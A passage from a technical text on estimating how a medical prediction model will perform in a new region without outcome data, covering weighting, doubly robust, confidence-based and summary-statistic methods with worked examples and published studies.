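Many differences between regions have no effect on a model's performance. A characteristic matters only if the model's loss varies with it, in which case Steingrimsson and colleagues call it a prediction error modifier. In the previous section's example, obesity is a modifier because the model is less accurate for obese patients. If the model were equally accurate for obese and non-obese patients, the share of obese patients could double without changing its overall accuracy. Analysts can look for these modifiers before they have any target data, because the source data contain both predictions and outcomes.

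Steingrimsson and colleagues simulated a numerical outcome that became less predictable as a characteristic X increased, and target patients tended to have higher values of X than source patients. Even a model of the correct form had a mean squared error of 45.8 in the target, but the estimate from source patients alone was 22.5. The correction described next gave an average estimate of 45.8 over 10,000 runs. For a model of the wrong form, the true error was 66.3, the source estimate was 34.5 and the corrected estimate was 66.3.

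### Weighting the source patients

The usual correction gives more weight to source patients who resemble those in the target region. Analysts pool the records from both regions and fit a model, often a logistic regression, that estimates the probability *p* that a record comes from the target. Each source patient gets the weight *p* / (1 − *p*), the odds of belonging to the target. The estimated loss in the target region is the weighted average of the source patients' losses.

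Suppose there are 1,000 records from each region, and 200 source patients and 350 target patients are obese. Each obese source patient gets a weight of 350 / 200 = 1.75, and each of the others gets 650 / 800 ≈ 0.81. The weighted source records then have the same proportion of obese patients as the target. With a single yes-or-no characteristic, this gives the same answer as the sum over subgroups. The regression can still estimate weights when there are twenty characteristics and few patients share some of the combinations.

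The weights can include characteristics that the prediction model does not use. In the previous section's vaccine example, 30% of patients in the source region are vaccinated, and a model without vaccination data predicts a 15.5% risk of severe illness for everyone. If 60% are vaccinated in the target region and both regions record vaccination, vaccinated source patients get a weight of 2 and unvaccinated ones 0.57. The weighted rate of severe illness is 11%, the true rate in the target region, so the model's predictions are too high there.

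Weighting has a cost, since an average that depends heavily on a few patients is less precise. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients who would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the obesity example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,141, so the 1,000 weighted patients give about as much precision as 877 unweighted ones. That loss is small, but it compounds when several characteristics differ between the regions. The figures in the table are for characteristics that each rise from 20% to 35% and are unrelated to one another.

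| Number of characteristics that shift | Effective size of 1,000 source patients | Weight of a patient with all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 877 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 769 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 674 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 518 | 16 |
| 10 | 268 | 269 |

With ten characteristics, the confidence interval is nearly twice as wide as it would be without weighting. If 10% of patients have the outcome, the effective sample of 268 includes only about 27 patients with it, well below the rule of thumb of 100 to 200 for a real validation. The effective sample can shrink less when characteristics tend to occur in the same patients, as obesity and diabetes do. But a large change in how common one characteristic is can shrink it more than modest changes in several. If a characteristic rises from 5% to 50%, 1,000 patients give an effective sample of only 190.

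The table also shows how overlap can fail in practice. With five characteristics, about 5 in every 1,000 target patients have all of them, but most samples of 1,000 source patients would contain nobody who does. Weighting cannot make up for the absence of these patients from a source sample.

### The doubly robust estimator

Weighting depends on a good model of which patients belong to which region. Analysts can instead model the loss. They use the source data to estimate the expected loss for each set of patient characteristics, apply that estimate to every target record and average the results. For the Brier score, they need only an estimate *r* of each patient's true risk, because the expected squared error of a prediction *f* is *r*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *r*)*f*². They have to get *r* from a separate model, since using *f* instead would assume that the predictions are right.

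Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, combine the two approaches:

estimate = average expected loss over target patients + weighted average over source patients of (actual loss − expected loss)

This estimator is called doubly robust because it gives the correct performance estimate in large samples if either the weights or the loss model is correct. In the obesity example, the model misclassifies 15% of non-obese patients and 30% of obese ones, so its true error rate in the target region is 0.65 × 15% + 0.35 × 30% = 20.25%.

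Suppose the loss model wrongly predicts the source average of 18% for every patient. The first term is then 18%. In the source, the actual error is 12 points higher than this for obese patients and 3 points lower for the others. With the right weights, the correction is 0.35 × 12 − 0.65 × 3 = 2.25 points, so the total is 20.25%.

Suppose the loss model is right but all the weights are wrongly set to 1. The first term is already 20.25%, and the correction is zero whatever the weights, because the actual and expected losses agree on average in each group. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 18%, the same as with no adjustment.

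The remaining bias generally depends on the product of the two models' errors, so if each is off by about 10%, the estimate is off by about 1%. Analysts can therefore use flexible machine-learning methods for both models, even though the errors of these methods shrink too slowly with sample size for an estimate based on either model alone to have reliable confidence intervals.

Morrison and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 people described by ten characteristics. They made a model wrong by leaving out the squared terms it needed.

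| Estimator of the target Brier score | Average error relative to the truth |
|---|---|
| Source result, unadjusted | −12% |
| Weighting, right model | +0.07% |
| Weighting, wrong model | −2.9% |
| Loss model, right | +0.08% |
| Loss model, wrong | −9.4% |
| Doubly robust, only the weights wrong | +0.05% |
| Doubly robust, only the loss model wrong | −0.15% |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | −6.4% |

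When both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimate was worse than simple weighting with the same wrong weights. Adding a second model therefore doesn't guarantee a better estimate, and in real data both models are probably somewhat wrong.

Morrison and colleagues then applied the method to a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The source data came from 25,825 participants in the National Lung Screening Trial who had CT scans. The target was all US adults who met the trial's entry criteria, represented by 189 people from a national health survey. The survey does not follow people over time, so it did not record who later developed cancer. In the trial, 6.3% of participants had not finished high school, compared with 36.2% of the survey group, and 4.1% had a history of cancer, compared with 22.3%. By the formula above, matching the groups on education alone would cut the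 effective sample size by about 60%.

The estimated Brier score in the target was 0.052 by weighting and 0.049 by both the loss model and the doubly robust method. All three estimates were substantially higher than the unadjusted source result. The standard error was 0.0075 for weighting, 0.0067 for the doubly robust method and 0.0049 for the loss model. Although the loss model had the smallest standard error, it did much worse than weighting in the simulation when it was wrong.

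To check the estimates against real outcomes, the study divided the trial's participants into an artificial source and target with different characteristics, and predicted which baseline scans would be positive. The true Brier score in the artificial target was 0.179. The unadjusted source result was off by 0.019, and the three adjusted estimates were off by less than 0.002. Because covariate shift held by design, this tested the arithmetic and the two helper models, but not whether covariate shift holds between real regions.

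### Several source studies, and measures other than the Brier score

*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several source studies. It pools the studies and weights each participant by the odds of belonging to the target population rather than to any of the studies. The overlap condition is then easier to satisfy, because each kind of target patient needs to appear in only one of the studies. For example, a study of younger patients and a study of older patients can together cover a region that has both.

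They also cover the AUC, sensitivity and specificity. The AUC compares ill patients with well ones, so each such pair of source patients is weighted by the product of the two patients' weights. In simulations with three studies, the adjusted estimates were nearly unbiased for every measure, while the pooled source result was off by 6% to 200%, depending on the measure.

The clinical example again concerns lung cancer within six years. It combines 22,920 people from the National Lung Screening Trial with 17,639 from a second screening trial. The target sample is 219 people from an earlier round of the national survey.

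| Measure | Pooled trials, unadjusted | Weighting | Loss or outcome model | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.704 | 0.689 |
| Sensitivity | 0.613 | 0.834 | 0.842 | 0.841 |
| Specificity | 0.673 | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
| Brier score | 0.054 | 0.072 | 0.084 | 0.082 |

The model ranks people about equally well in both populations, but at the same cutoff it flags a far larger share of the target population. That makes sense, because people in the survey had smoked for longer and had more diabetes and heart disease. A clinic that relied on the trials' specificity would plan far too few follow-up appointments.

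These estimates warrant caution because there are no outcomes to check them against and a similar analysis gave a different result. The doubly robust Brier score here is 0.082, but Morrison and colleagues estimated 0.049 for a similar model and nearly the same target population. The two analyses used different survey years, trial arms and patient characteristics. Whatever the cause, the difference of 0.033 is much larger than either analysis's standard error, which measures only sampling uncertainty.

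Analysts who know how common the outcome is in the target region can relax the assumption of covariate shift. Steingrimsson and colleagues assume instead that every patient's odds of the outcome differ between the regions by one constant factor, which they choose so that the average risk matches the known frequency. In the earlier model with one risk factor, the risk is 10% without the factor and 60% with it. If 35% of target patients have the factor, case mix alone implies that 27.5% will have the outcome. If the known figure is 35%, everyone's odds must be multiplied by about 1.65, which gives risks of about 15% and 71%. Adjusting for case mix first keeps the cases it explains from being counted again in the odds multiplier. Several source studies allow a partial check, because estimates carried over from each study separately should agree. If they do not, at least one assumption is wrong.

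Source outcomes can also be incomplete. *Beyond the Training Distribution* studies intensive-care outcomes that are known only for patients whose doctors ordered a test. It adds a second weight, one divided by the patient's chance of being tested. If doctors test 20% of one kind of patient and 80% of another, a tested patient of the first kind counts as 5 people and one of the second kind as 1.25. In experiments with real patient characteristics and simulated outcomes, correcting only for covariate shift made the model's error look too high at all three target hospitals, and this bias grew as testing depended more on patients' characteristics. The doubly robust estimator that corrected for both covariate shift and selective testing had the least bias. But when the researchers introduced concept shift, by making patients with the same characteristics have different risks in the source and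 target, every estimator they tried became biased, including the doubly robust one.

### Using the model's own confidence

Some methods need only the model's predictions for the target patients. For a yes-or-no classification, a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the predicted class. For example, a model that predicts a 20% risk for a patient classifies that patient as healthy with 80% confidence.

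*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) explains that average confidence equals accuracy if the model is perfectly calibrated. Of the ten patients in the first section, five have a predicted risk of 20% (80% confidence that the outcome won't occur) and five have a predicted risk of 60% (60% confidence that it will). The average confidence is therefore 70%, which is also the accuracy. In the region where 90 of 100 patients have a 20% risk, both are 78%.

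If the same model halves every risk, it predicts 10% and 30%. Its average confidence among the ten patients is 80%, but its accuracy is 60%. In the second region, its average confidence is 88% and its accuracy is 76%.

Guillory and colleagues proposed the difference of confidences, which allows for this kind of error. It adds the change in average confidence to the accuracy measured in the source. For the halved model, the estimate is 60% + (88% − 80%) = 68%, which is 8 points below the true 76% but closer than either the source accuracy or the average confidence. The method assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same in both regions.

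Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced average thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a model is right about 80% of source patients. The analyst finds the confidence level that the model exceeds for 80% of those patients, say 0.65. If the model's confidence exceeds 0.65 for only 70% of target patients, its estimated accuracy there is 70%. The method assumes only that the number of patients above the threshold keeps matching the number of correct answers, even if the patients above it are not the ones classified correctly.

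On new collections of everyday photographs, after calibration on the source, performance estimates from average confidence were off by 6.0 percentage points on average, those from the difference of confidences by 5.8, and those from average thresholded confidence by 0.8. Without calibration, the errors were 18.1, 8.1 and 2.1 points, respectively. But when the new images showed kinds of animal missing from the training data, the errors were 26, 26 and 11 points even after calibration. This is a failure of overlap, and it would affect a hospital whose patients include a group that the source lacked.

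Calibration in the source may not carry over either, as *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) points out. The previous section's rule that a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under covariate shift applies only to a model that gives the right risk for every set of characteristics. A model that is right only on average can lose its calibration. Suppose a model gives everyone a 20% risk, when the true risk is 36% for obese patients and 16% for others. Where 20% of patients are obese, the average risk is 20% and the model looks well calibrated. Where 35% are obese, the average risk is 23% and accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. Average confidence and the difference of confidences still give 80%, because the predictions are the same in both places. No method that uses only the predictions could detect the fall, but weighting by obesity gives the correct 77%.

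Garg and colleagues proved that no method can work for every kind of shift. In the example with one risk factor, suppose 27.5% of target patients have it, up from 20% in the source. Under covariate shift, 24% of target patients have the outcome and the original model's Brier score is 0.13. Under label shift, 35% have the outcome and the Brier score is 0.18. The target records would look identical in both cases, so an analyst has to use knowledge of the regions to judge which shift is more plausible.

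### How the confidence methods have done on medical images

In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on three large collections of chest X-rays. They trained models to detect three conditions in each collection, estimated each model's performance on new images from all three collections, and compared the estimates with the actual performance. They also adapted two methods to treat flagged and unflagged patients separately. The adapted versions estimate the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, from which any measure such as accuracy or sensitivity can be calculated. The table shows the average estimation error, where 0.05 means five percentage points for accuracy or sensitivity.

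| Method | Accuracy, same collection | Accuracy, other collections | AUC, other collections | Sensitivity, other collections | Positive predictive value, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.024 | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.124 | 0.476 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.003 | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.160 | 0.236 |
| Thresholded confidence, separate groups | 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.148 |
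| Difference of confidences | 0.003 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.146 | 0.192 |
| Difference of confidences, separate groups | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.155 |

Nearly all the methods estimated performance very well where the model was developed, but estimates aren't needed there. Elsewhere, the best version estimated accuracy to within about three percentage points, but the errors for sensitivity and positive predictive value were too large for most clinical decisions. The AUC errors ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, which is as large as many real changes in AUC between hospitals, so the estimates may be no better than reusing the source AUC.

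Flühmann and colleagues changed the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 38% to values between 5% and 95%. None of the methods estimated performance reliably, and the average confidence method was accurate only where the model happened to be well calibrated. In a separate test, they added white bars to the images so that the model learned to associate the bars with disease. As the proportion of images that broke this pattern grew, the estimates fell less than the real performance did, so a hospital relying on them would have underestimated the decline.

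Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each predicted diagnosis, since models tend to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones. They tested this on skin-lesion images from seven outside datasets and on two sets of everyday photographs. Averaged over the three tasks and several methods, the adjustment reduced the error in estimated performance from 6.6 to 5.8 points for accuracy, from 0.092 to 0.060 for the AUC and from 20 to 15 points for sensitivity. The estimates were again least accurate for sensitivity, and because the averages include everyday photographs, they are an uncertain guide to medical use.

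Choosing between models is easier than estimating their performance, because only their order matters. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six general-purpose chest X-ray models without target outcomes, in three transfers between hospitals. The best rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, which means that only two adjacent models were swapped. A hospital could use such a ranking to pick a model, but it would still not know whether the top-ranked model was good enough to use.

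## Estimating performance from published summary statistics

Most medical papers include a table of the patients' characteristics, and many give separate columns for patients with and without the outcome. El-Hay and Yanover developed a way to estimate a model's performance from such a table and the source patients' records. Their method weights the source patients so that their summary statistics match the target's table, then measures the model's performance on the weighted patients.

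### Finding the weights

The analyst first chooses which published statistics to match. Each must be an average over patients of something the source records also contain. El-Hay and Yanover match the averages of x × y, x × (1 − y) and y, where x is a characteristic such as obesity and y is the outcome, both coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average of y is the share of patients with the outcome. The average of x × y is the share who are obese and have the outcome, and dividing it by the average of y gives the obesity rate among patients with the outcome. For a measurement such as age, also matching the average of x² in each outcome group fixes the variance in that group.

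Call patient i's list of these quantities z_i and the target's published averages μ. The weights w_i cannot be negative, they must add up to 1, and they must reproduce the table:

sum over source patients of (w_i × z_i) = μ

With 5,000 source patients and 30 statistics, infinitely many sets of weights usually meet these conditions, including some that put nearly all the weight on a few dozen patients. El-Hay and Yanover pick the set closest to equal weights, which is the one with the highest entropy:

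entropy = −sum of w_i × log(w_i)

Entropy is highest when every patient has the same weight. El-Hay and Yanover show that the solution always has the same form:

w_i is proportional to exp(ν · z_i)

Here ν contains one number for each statistic, so the computer has to find only 30 numbers to fix all 5,000 weights.

The analyst then calculates the Brier score or the AUC on the weighted patients, as in the previous section. The weights do not depend on the model's predictions, so the analyst can use the same set to compare several models.

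The odds *p* / (1 − *p*) used as weights in the previous section are, like entropy weights, exponentials of a weighted sum. Fitting the logistic regression that gives those odds requires individual records from the target region, whereas entropy weighting requires only the averages. Drug researchers use entropy weighting to compare their own trial patients with an outside group for which they have only published averages. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025) describes this method, called matching-adjusted indirect comparison, and notes that it assumes a logistic regression model but does not fit it to individual records.

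### An example with four groups

Suppose 20% of source patients die, and obesity is present in 40% of those who die and 20% of those who survive. A published table for the target region gives a death rate of 35%, with obesity in 50% of those who die and 25% of those who survive. These figures determine the share of patients in each region who fall into each of four groups, defined by death and obesity. A group's weight is its share of the target divided by its share of the source, so the weights average 1 across source patients.

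| Group | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Model's accuracy in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obese, died | 8% | 17.5% | 2.19 | 0.7 |
| Not obese, died | 12% | 17.5% | 1.46 | 0.5 |
| Obese, survived | 16% | 16.25% | 1.02 | 0.8 |
| Not obese, survived | 64% | 48.75% | 0.76 | 0.9 |

The model's accuracy in the source is 0.08 × 0.7 + 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.82. With the target's shares, its accuracy is 0.175 × 0.7 + 0.175 × 0.5 + 0.1625 × 0.8 + 0.4875 × 0.9, or about 0.78.

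Because the weights have an exponential form, each statistic multiplies the weight by a fixed factor. Non-obese survivors have a weight of 0.762. Death multiplies it by 1.915, obesity in a survivor by 1.333, and obesity in a patient who died by 1.5. An obese patient who died therefore has a weight of 0.762 × 1.915 × 1.5 = 2.19. With only four groups, the three statistics determine the weighted size of each group, and the entropy rule only makes the weights equal within each group.

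In this example, the risk of death differs between the regions. Among obese patients, 33% die in the source and 52% in the target, compared with 16% and 26% among other patients. The covariate shift assumption therefore fails. The label shift assumption fails too, because obesity is more common in the target both among patients who die and among those who survive. The estimate is still right as long as the model's accuracy within each of the four groups defined by obesity and outcome is the same in both regions. A table split by outcome shows the difference in risk, which target records without outcomes could not.

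A second target region illustrates how much it helps to split the obesity rate by outcome. It has the same death rate as the example and the same overall obesity rate of about 34%, but 25% of patients who died were obese, compared with 38% of survivors. Obese patients there are therefore less likely to die than others.

| Statistics the analyst matches | Estimated accuracy, first region | Estimated accuracy, second region |
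|---|---|---|
| None (source result) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Overall obesity rate | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Overall obesity rate and death rate | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Death rate, and obesity rate by outcome | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Actual accuracy | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The obesity rate alone is almost useless here. In the first region, the death rate supplies nearly all the missing information because obese patients have a higher risk there, as in the source. In the second region they don't, and only the split table shows this.

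### When no weights fit the table

Sometimes no set of weights can reproduce the target's statistics. If 2% of target patients have had a kidney transplant and no source patient has, the weighted share in the source will always be 0%. If rounding makes the published shares of the age groups add up to 99.9%, no weights can match all of them, because the weighted shares always add up to 100%.

For these cases El-Hay and Yanover relax the problem and look for the weights that minimize

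distance between weighted and published statistics + λ × divergence from equal weights

The divergence is the sum of w_i × log(n × w_i), where n is the number of source patients, and it is zero when all weights are equal. El-Hay and Yanover set λ to one millionth, so matching the statistics closely counts for far more than keeping the weights even. In the transplant case, the other statistics may still match, but the estimate then describes a target population without transplant patients. El-Hay and Yanover list having to choose λ as a limitation, since it can lead to several different solutions. They expect the problem to be common for models with many inputs and too few source patients.

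A failed match also suggests that the overlap condition does not hold. Here the condition covers outcomes as well as characteristics, so if some target patients under 40 die, the source data must include patients under 40 who died.

A successful match does not prove overlap. A source might include people over 80 and people on dialysis, but nobody over 80 who is on dialysis. The weights could still reproduce the target's percentage of each group, even if many of the target's dialysis patients are over 80.

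The later version of the software runs several checks for missing patients before it calculates any weights. It then compares each weighted statistic with the published one and rejects the estimate if any standardized difference (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation) exceeds 0.1. For a characteristic present in half the patients, this limit allows a gap of about 5 percentage points. For one present in 2%, it allows about 1.4 points, which is a large error for a condition that rare.

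### What the weights assume about everything the table omits

Most published figures are marginals, so the weights determine how the characteristics combine. The entropy rule changes the combinations in the source as little as the target's table allows. For two yes-or-no characteristics, such as obesity and being over 65, it keeps the odds ratio between them the same as among source patients with the same outcome. Many populations could have produced the target's table, and the method assumes that the real one is close to the one most similar to the source. El-Hay and Yanover call this assumption proximity.

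Suppose 30% of target patients are obese and 40% are over 65, and the two traits are unrelated in the source. Then 12% of patients in the weighted source will have both. If the model misclassifies 40% of those patients and 10% of everybody else, its estimated error rate is 13.6%. But if 25% of the target's patients are both obese and over 65, which the table would not show, the true error rate is 17.5%.

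Older methods share this weakness. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) describes raking, which adjusts the weights to match one characteristic, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match. For grouped characteristics, raking produces the same weights as entropy weighting, but measurements such as age must first be divided into groups. Entropy weighting can use a measurement directly, but it usually matches only the average and variance. Two regions where patients' ages have the same average and variance can still have quite different numbers of patients over 85.

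The unreported combinations do not always matter. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) sets out two conditions, either of which is enough for entropy weights to give the right average in large samples if covariate shift holds. One is that the true weights have the exponential form, with only the matched statistics in the exponent. The other is that the expected value of the quantity being averaged is a weighted sum of the matched statistics. The paper is about estimating average outcomes, such as death rates, but the argument applies equally to an average of a model's errors.

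For errors, the second condition means that the effects of different characteristics add up. Say the model misclassifies 10% of patients who are neither obese nor over 65, and each characteristic adds 15 percentage points. The error rate in the target is then 10 + 0.30 × 15 + 0.40 × 15 = 20.5%, regardless of how many patients are both obese and over 65. An analyst can check in the source records whether errors add up this way before looking for any target data.

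Sheng and colleagues simulated what happens when neither condition holds. Their outcome depended on a combination of two characteristics, and the regions differed in how often that combination occurred. But the target's table gave only the average of each characteristic and the average square of one. With 1,000 patients in each region, the unadjusted source rate of a yes-or-no outcome underestimated the target's rate by 3.6 percentage points when the combination shifted moderately and by 5.2 points when it shifted more. Entropy weighting reduced these errors to 1.4 and 1.9 points.

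The remaining errors did not shrink with larger samples, so the confidence intervals became misleading. In the case with the larger shift, the 95% interval contained the true value 88% of the time with 500 source and 250 target patients, but only 76% with 1,000 of each. When the true weights had the exponential form, the errors were 0.1 points or less and the intervals worked as they should.

As a remedy, Sheng and colleagues suggest writing a formula for the weights that includes a combination of characteristics, even though the table does not report it, and using the published averages to fit the formula. The formula can have at most one more unknown than there are published statistics, so adding a combination may mean leaving something else out. In the simulations, this method removed nearly all the error when the formula was right, but when it was wrong, the results were about as biased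 as those from entropy weighting.

They tried both methods on American cancer registry data. The source was 3,140 breast cancer patients with a median household income above $75,000, diagnosed in 2010, and the target was 1,395 patients with an income below $40,000, diagnosed in 2015. They estimated the share of target patients who had died by each of the first 24 months. Of the six characteristics in the table, age differed most, with 54.6% of the source and 64.5% of the target aged 60 or over. Entropy weighting brought the estimated death rates closer to the true ones but left a gap.

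Sheng and colleagues then tried adding three combinations to the formula, one at a time. A statistical test that needs only the published averages rejected two of them, but not the combination of tumour size and age. With that combination included, the estimates were close to the true death rates, which fell within the 95% confidence interval. This is encouraging, but the two groups also differed in wealth and year of diagnosis. Poorer patients may die more often than richer ones with the same recorded characteristics, and a formula could compensate for such a difference by chance.

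The estimate also becomes less precise as the target group gets smaller. El-Hay and Yanover calculate confidence intervals by resampling only the source patients, so their intervals leave out the chance variation in the published table. In one simulation by Sheng and colleagues with 500 source patients, reducing the target group from 500 to 250 increased the standard deviation of the estimate by about a quarter.

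### Simulated patients

El-Hay and Yanover first tested their method on simulated patients with ten characteristics and a hidden variable, such as general health, that influenced both the characteristics and the outcome. They trained a logistic regression on source patients, then simulated a target population in which the direct effect of one important characteristic on the outcome was a fifth as large, so the test included concept shift. The target's table gave the average and variance of every characteristic, separately for patients with and without the outcome.

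The table did not report how the characteristics were correlated. El-Hay and Yanover varied how much these correlations changed between the regions and simulated 200 models for each setting. The results below are averages for samples of 5,000 patients.

| Change in unreported correlations | AUC in source | AUC in target | Estimation error | Divergence from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.841 | 0.726 | 0.011 | 0.41 |
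| Medium | 0.850 | 0.735 | 0.019 | 1.37 |
| Strong | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.043 | 4.04 |

Reusing the source AUC would have given an error of about 0.115 in every row. The estimate removed about 90% of that error in the easiest setting and over 60% in the hardest. It could account for concept shift because the table was split by outcome. When a characteristic stops predicting the outcome, its averages among patients with and without the outcome move closer together, and the weights reproduce that change.

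The divergence grew with the estimation error, and an analyst can calculate it without knowing the true AUC. Weights with a divergence of 4.04 are as uneven as equal weights on 88 of the 5,000 patients and zero on the rest. In the four-group example above, the divergence was 0.07. El-Hay and Yanover do not propose a cutoff, but an estimate based on weights as uneven as those in the last row deserves little trust.

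### Colitis patients in four countries of the UK

The next test used real records from British general practices. El-Hay and Yanover trained two models on patients in England to predict which people with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, would need bowel surgery or die within three years. The target regions were Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. One model was a logistic regression and the other combined many decision trees. The researchers repeated the procedure for 200 random divisions of the English patients into training and test groups.

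| | England | Wales | Northern Ireland | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,469 | 1,255 | 772 | 1,772 |
| Average age | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| Smoking | 23.6% | 24.9% | 28.6% | 27.3% |
| Taking steroids | 29.9% | 32.5% | 29.0% | 37.7% |
| Surgery or death within 3 years | 13.9% | 16.2% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

The estimated AUCs were much closer to the actual ones than the English AUC was. Of the study's tests, this is the most similar to moving a model between regions of one country, but it was fairly easy. The populations were similar, and the records came from one database of general practices, so the regions probably differed less in how they recorded patients than separate hospital systems would. Northern Ireland also had only 123 patients with the outcome, near the bottom of the 100 to 200 that a direct validation needs, so its actual AUC was uncertain.

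El-Hay and Yanover also divided the English patients by age, which produced a much larger change. In one experiment, the models were trained on patients aged 64 or under, 8.1% of whom had the outcome, and the target was older patients, 30.8% of whom did. In the other, the models were trained on patients over 34 and the target was younger patients, with outcome rates of 16.1% and 7.3%. They removed age from the data to imitate an important unrecorded factor. The estimates were close to the actual AUCs, especially for the younger target patients, where the AUC had changed a lot.

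### Stroke scores in American databases

El-Hay and Yanover had all the records for the colitis tests and hid some of them, but for the stroke test they had only what other researchers had published about the target patients. In *Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction*, Reps, Williams and colleagues (2020) had tested five scores that predict stroke in women with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They ran the scores on databases in the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, and published the patients' characteristics and the AUCs.

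El-Hay and Yanover used British general practice records as the source and weighted the women in them to match each target database's published shares of age groups, former smokers and illnesses such as diabetes and hypertension. They could test only three of the five scores because the statistics needed for the other two were missing. Missing statistics also ruled out the Korean and Dutch databases, so all seven remaining targets were American. The table gives the AUCs that Reps and colleagues measured in the six databases with results for women of all ages.

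| Database | Women | Strokes within a year | ATRIA score | CHADS2 score | Q-Stroke score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' private insurance | 61,224 | 1.3% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Medicaid, for people on low incomes | 33,262 | 4.6% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Optum insurance claims | 139,376 | 3.5% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Optum health records | 189,815 | 1.1% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Columbia University hospital | 5,758 | 5.0% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
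| Stanford hospitals | 4,456 | 1.3% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

For ATRIA, the estimate's confidence interval included the actual AUC in three of the six databases. In two others it did not, but the estimate was still closer to the actual AUC than the British result was. In the sixth, the estimate was no closer than the British result. The results for the other two scores, and for women aged 65 or over, were broadly similar.

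This performance is much weaker than in the earlier tests, and the data show some of the reasons. Stanford had only about 57 strokes, so its own AUC for ATRIA could have been anywhere from 0.44 to 0.60. An estimate that also has a wide interval can overlap that range without being precise. More seriously, the source and target outcomes differed. El-Hay and Yanover counted deaths as well as strokes in the British data, because general practices may not record the strokes of patients who die. Reps and colleagues counted only strokes recorded in a hospital or emergency department. Weighting patients by their characteristics cannot remove that difference.

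The American databases also differ from each other. The stroke rate was 3.5% in Optum's insurance claims and 1.1% in its health records, a gap that probably has more to do with what each database records than with how many women had strokes. A published table gives only the rate, so an analyst relying on it would have to guess the cause.

### A hundred transfers between five American databases

In 2023 El-Hay and Yanover repeated the exercise on a larger scale with Jenna Reps, who had led the stroke study. Their paper, *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, used five databases in the common format of OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), an international network of researchers who study health records. The models predicted whether patients taking medication for major depression would have a fracture, a seizure, diarrhoea,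 insomnia or gastrointestinal bleeding for the first time in the year after diagnosis.

They built a small model that used only sex and five-year age groups, and a larger one that added 84 items of medical history. They trained both for each outcome in each database and applied them to the other four, giving 100 possible transfers for each kind of model. The weights matched only the characteristics that the model used, split by outcome.

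The databases cover very different populations. The last column of the table shows the Brier score for fractures of a rule that gives every patient the average risk.

| Database | Patients | Aged 65 or over | Fracture within a year | Brier score of the average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' private insurance | 2,365,324 | 0.7% | 0.41% | 0.004 |
| Medicaid | 660,158 | 3.0% | 0.67% | 0.007 |
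| Retirees' insurance | 205,789 | 97.2% | 2.08% | 0.020 |
| Optum health records | 3,309,284 | 20.6% | 0.62% | 0.006 |
| Optum insurance claims | 1,678,579 | 30.3% | 0.99% | 0.010 |

The estimated Brier scores were very accurate for both kinds of model. El-Hay and colleagues left the explanation to future work, but the table suggests that the rarity of the outcomes may be the reason. When an outcome is this rare, the Brier score depends almost entirely on the outcome rate, which the published statistics include. An analyst could probably have estimated most of these Brier scores well from that rate alone, so the result is weak evidence that the method can detect poor calibration.

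The AUC is a harder test because it does not follow from the outcome rate. For most of the larger models, the estimated AUC was closer to the actual AUC than the source AUC was. For the age-and-sex models, the estimated AUC was sometimes further from the actual AUC than the source AUC was.

This is surprising, because the AUC of an age-and-sex model depends only on the mix of ages and sexes in each outcome group, and the table gives almost all of that. The largest misses are probably due to a lack of suitable source patients. Only 2.8% of the retirees, about 5,800 people, were between 20 and 64, and they would have to represent almost everybody in the employees' database. If fractures were as rare among them as among the employees, they would include only about 24 cases. In some of the transfers where the age-and-sex estimate did badly, the larger model produced no estimate, which El-Hay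 and colleagues take as a sign of large differences that age and sex alone could not reveal. In other transfers, the AUC may hardly have changed, which would make the source result hard to beat.

The summary statistics for a larger model seem to capture more of the difference between the populations and to make a lack of overlap easier to detect. An analyst with a simple model could also match characteristics that the model does not use, if both regions report them, but each added statistic makes the weights less even.

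All five databases are American, and El-Hay and colleagues propose testing across geographies as a next step. They expect that a model will still need full external validation before use. They suggest using the estimates earlier, to compare candidate models of moderate size and rule out poor ones.

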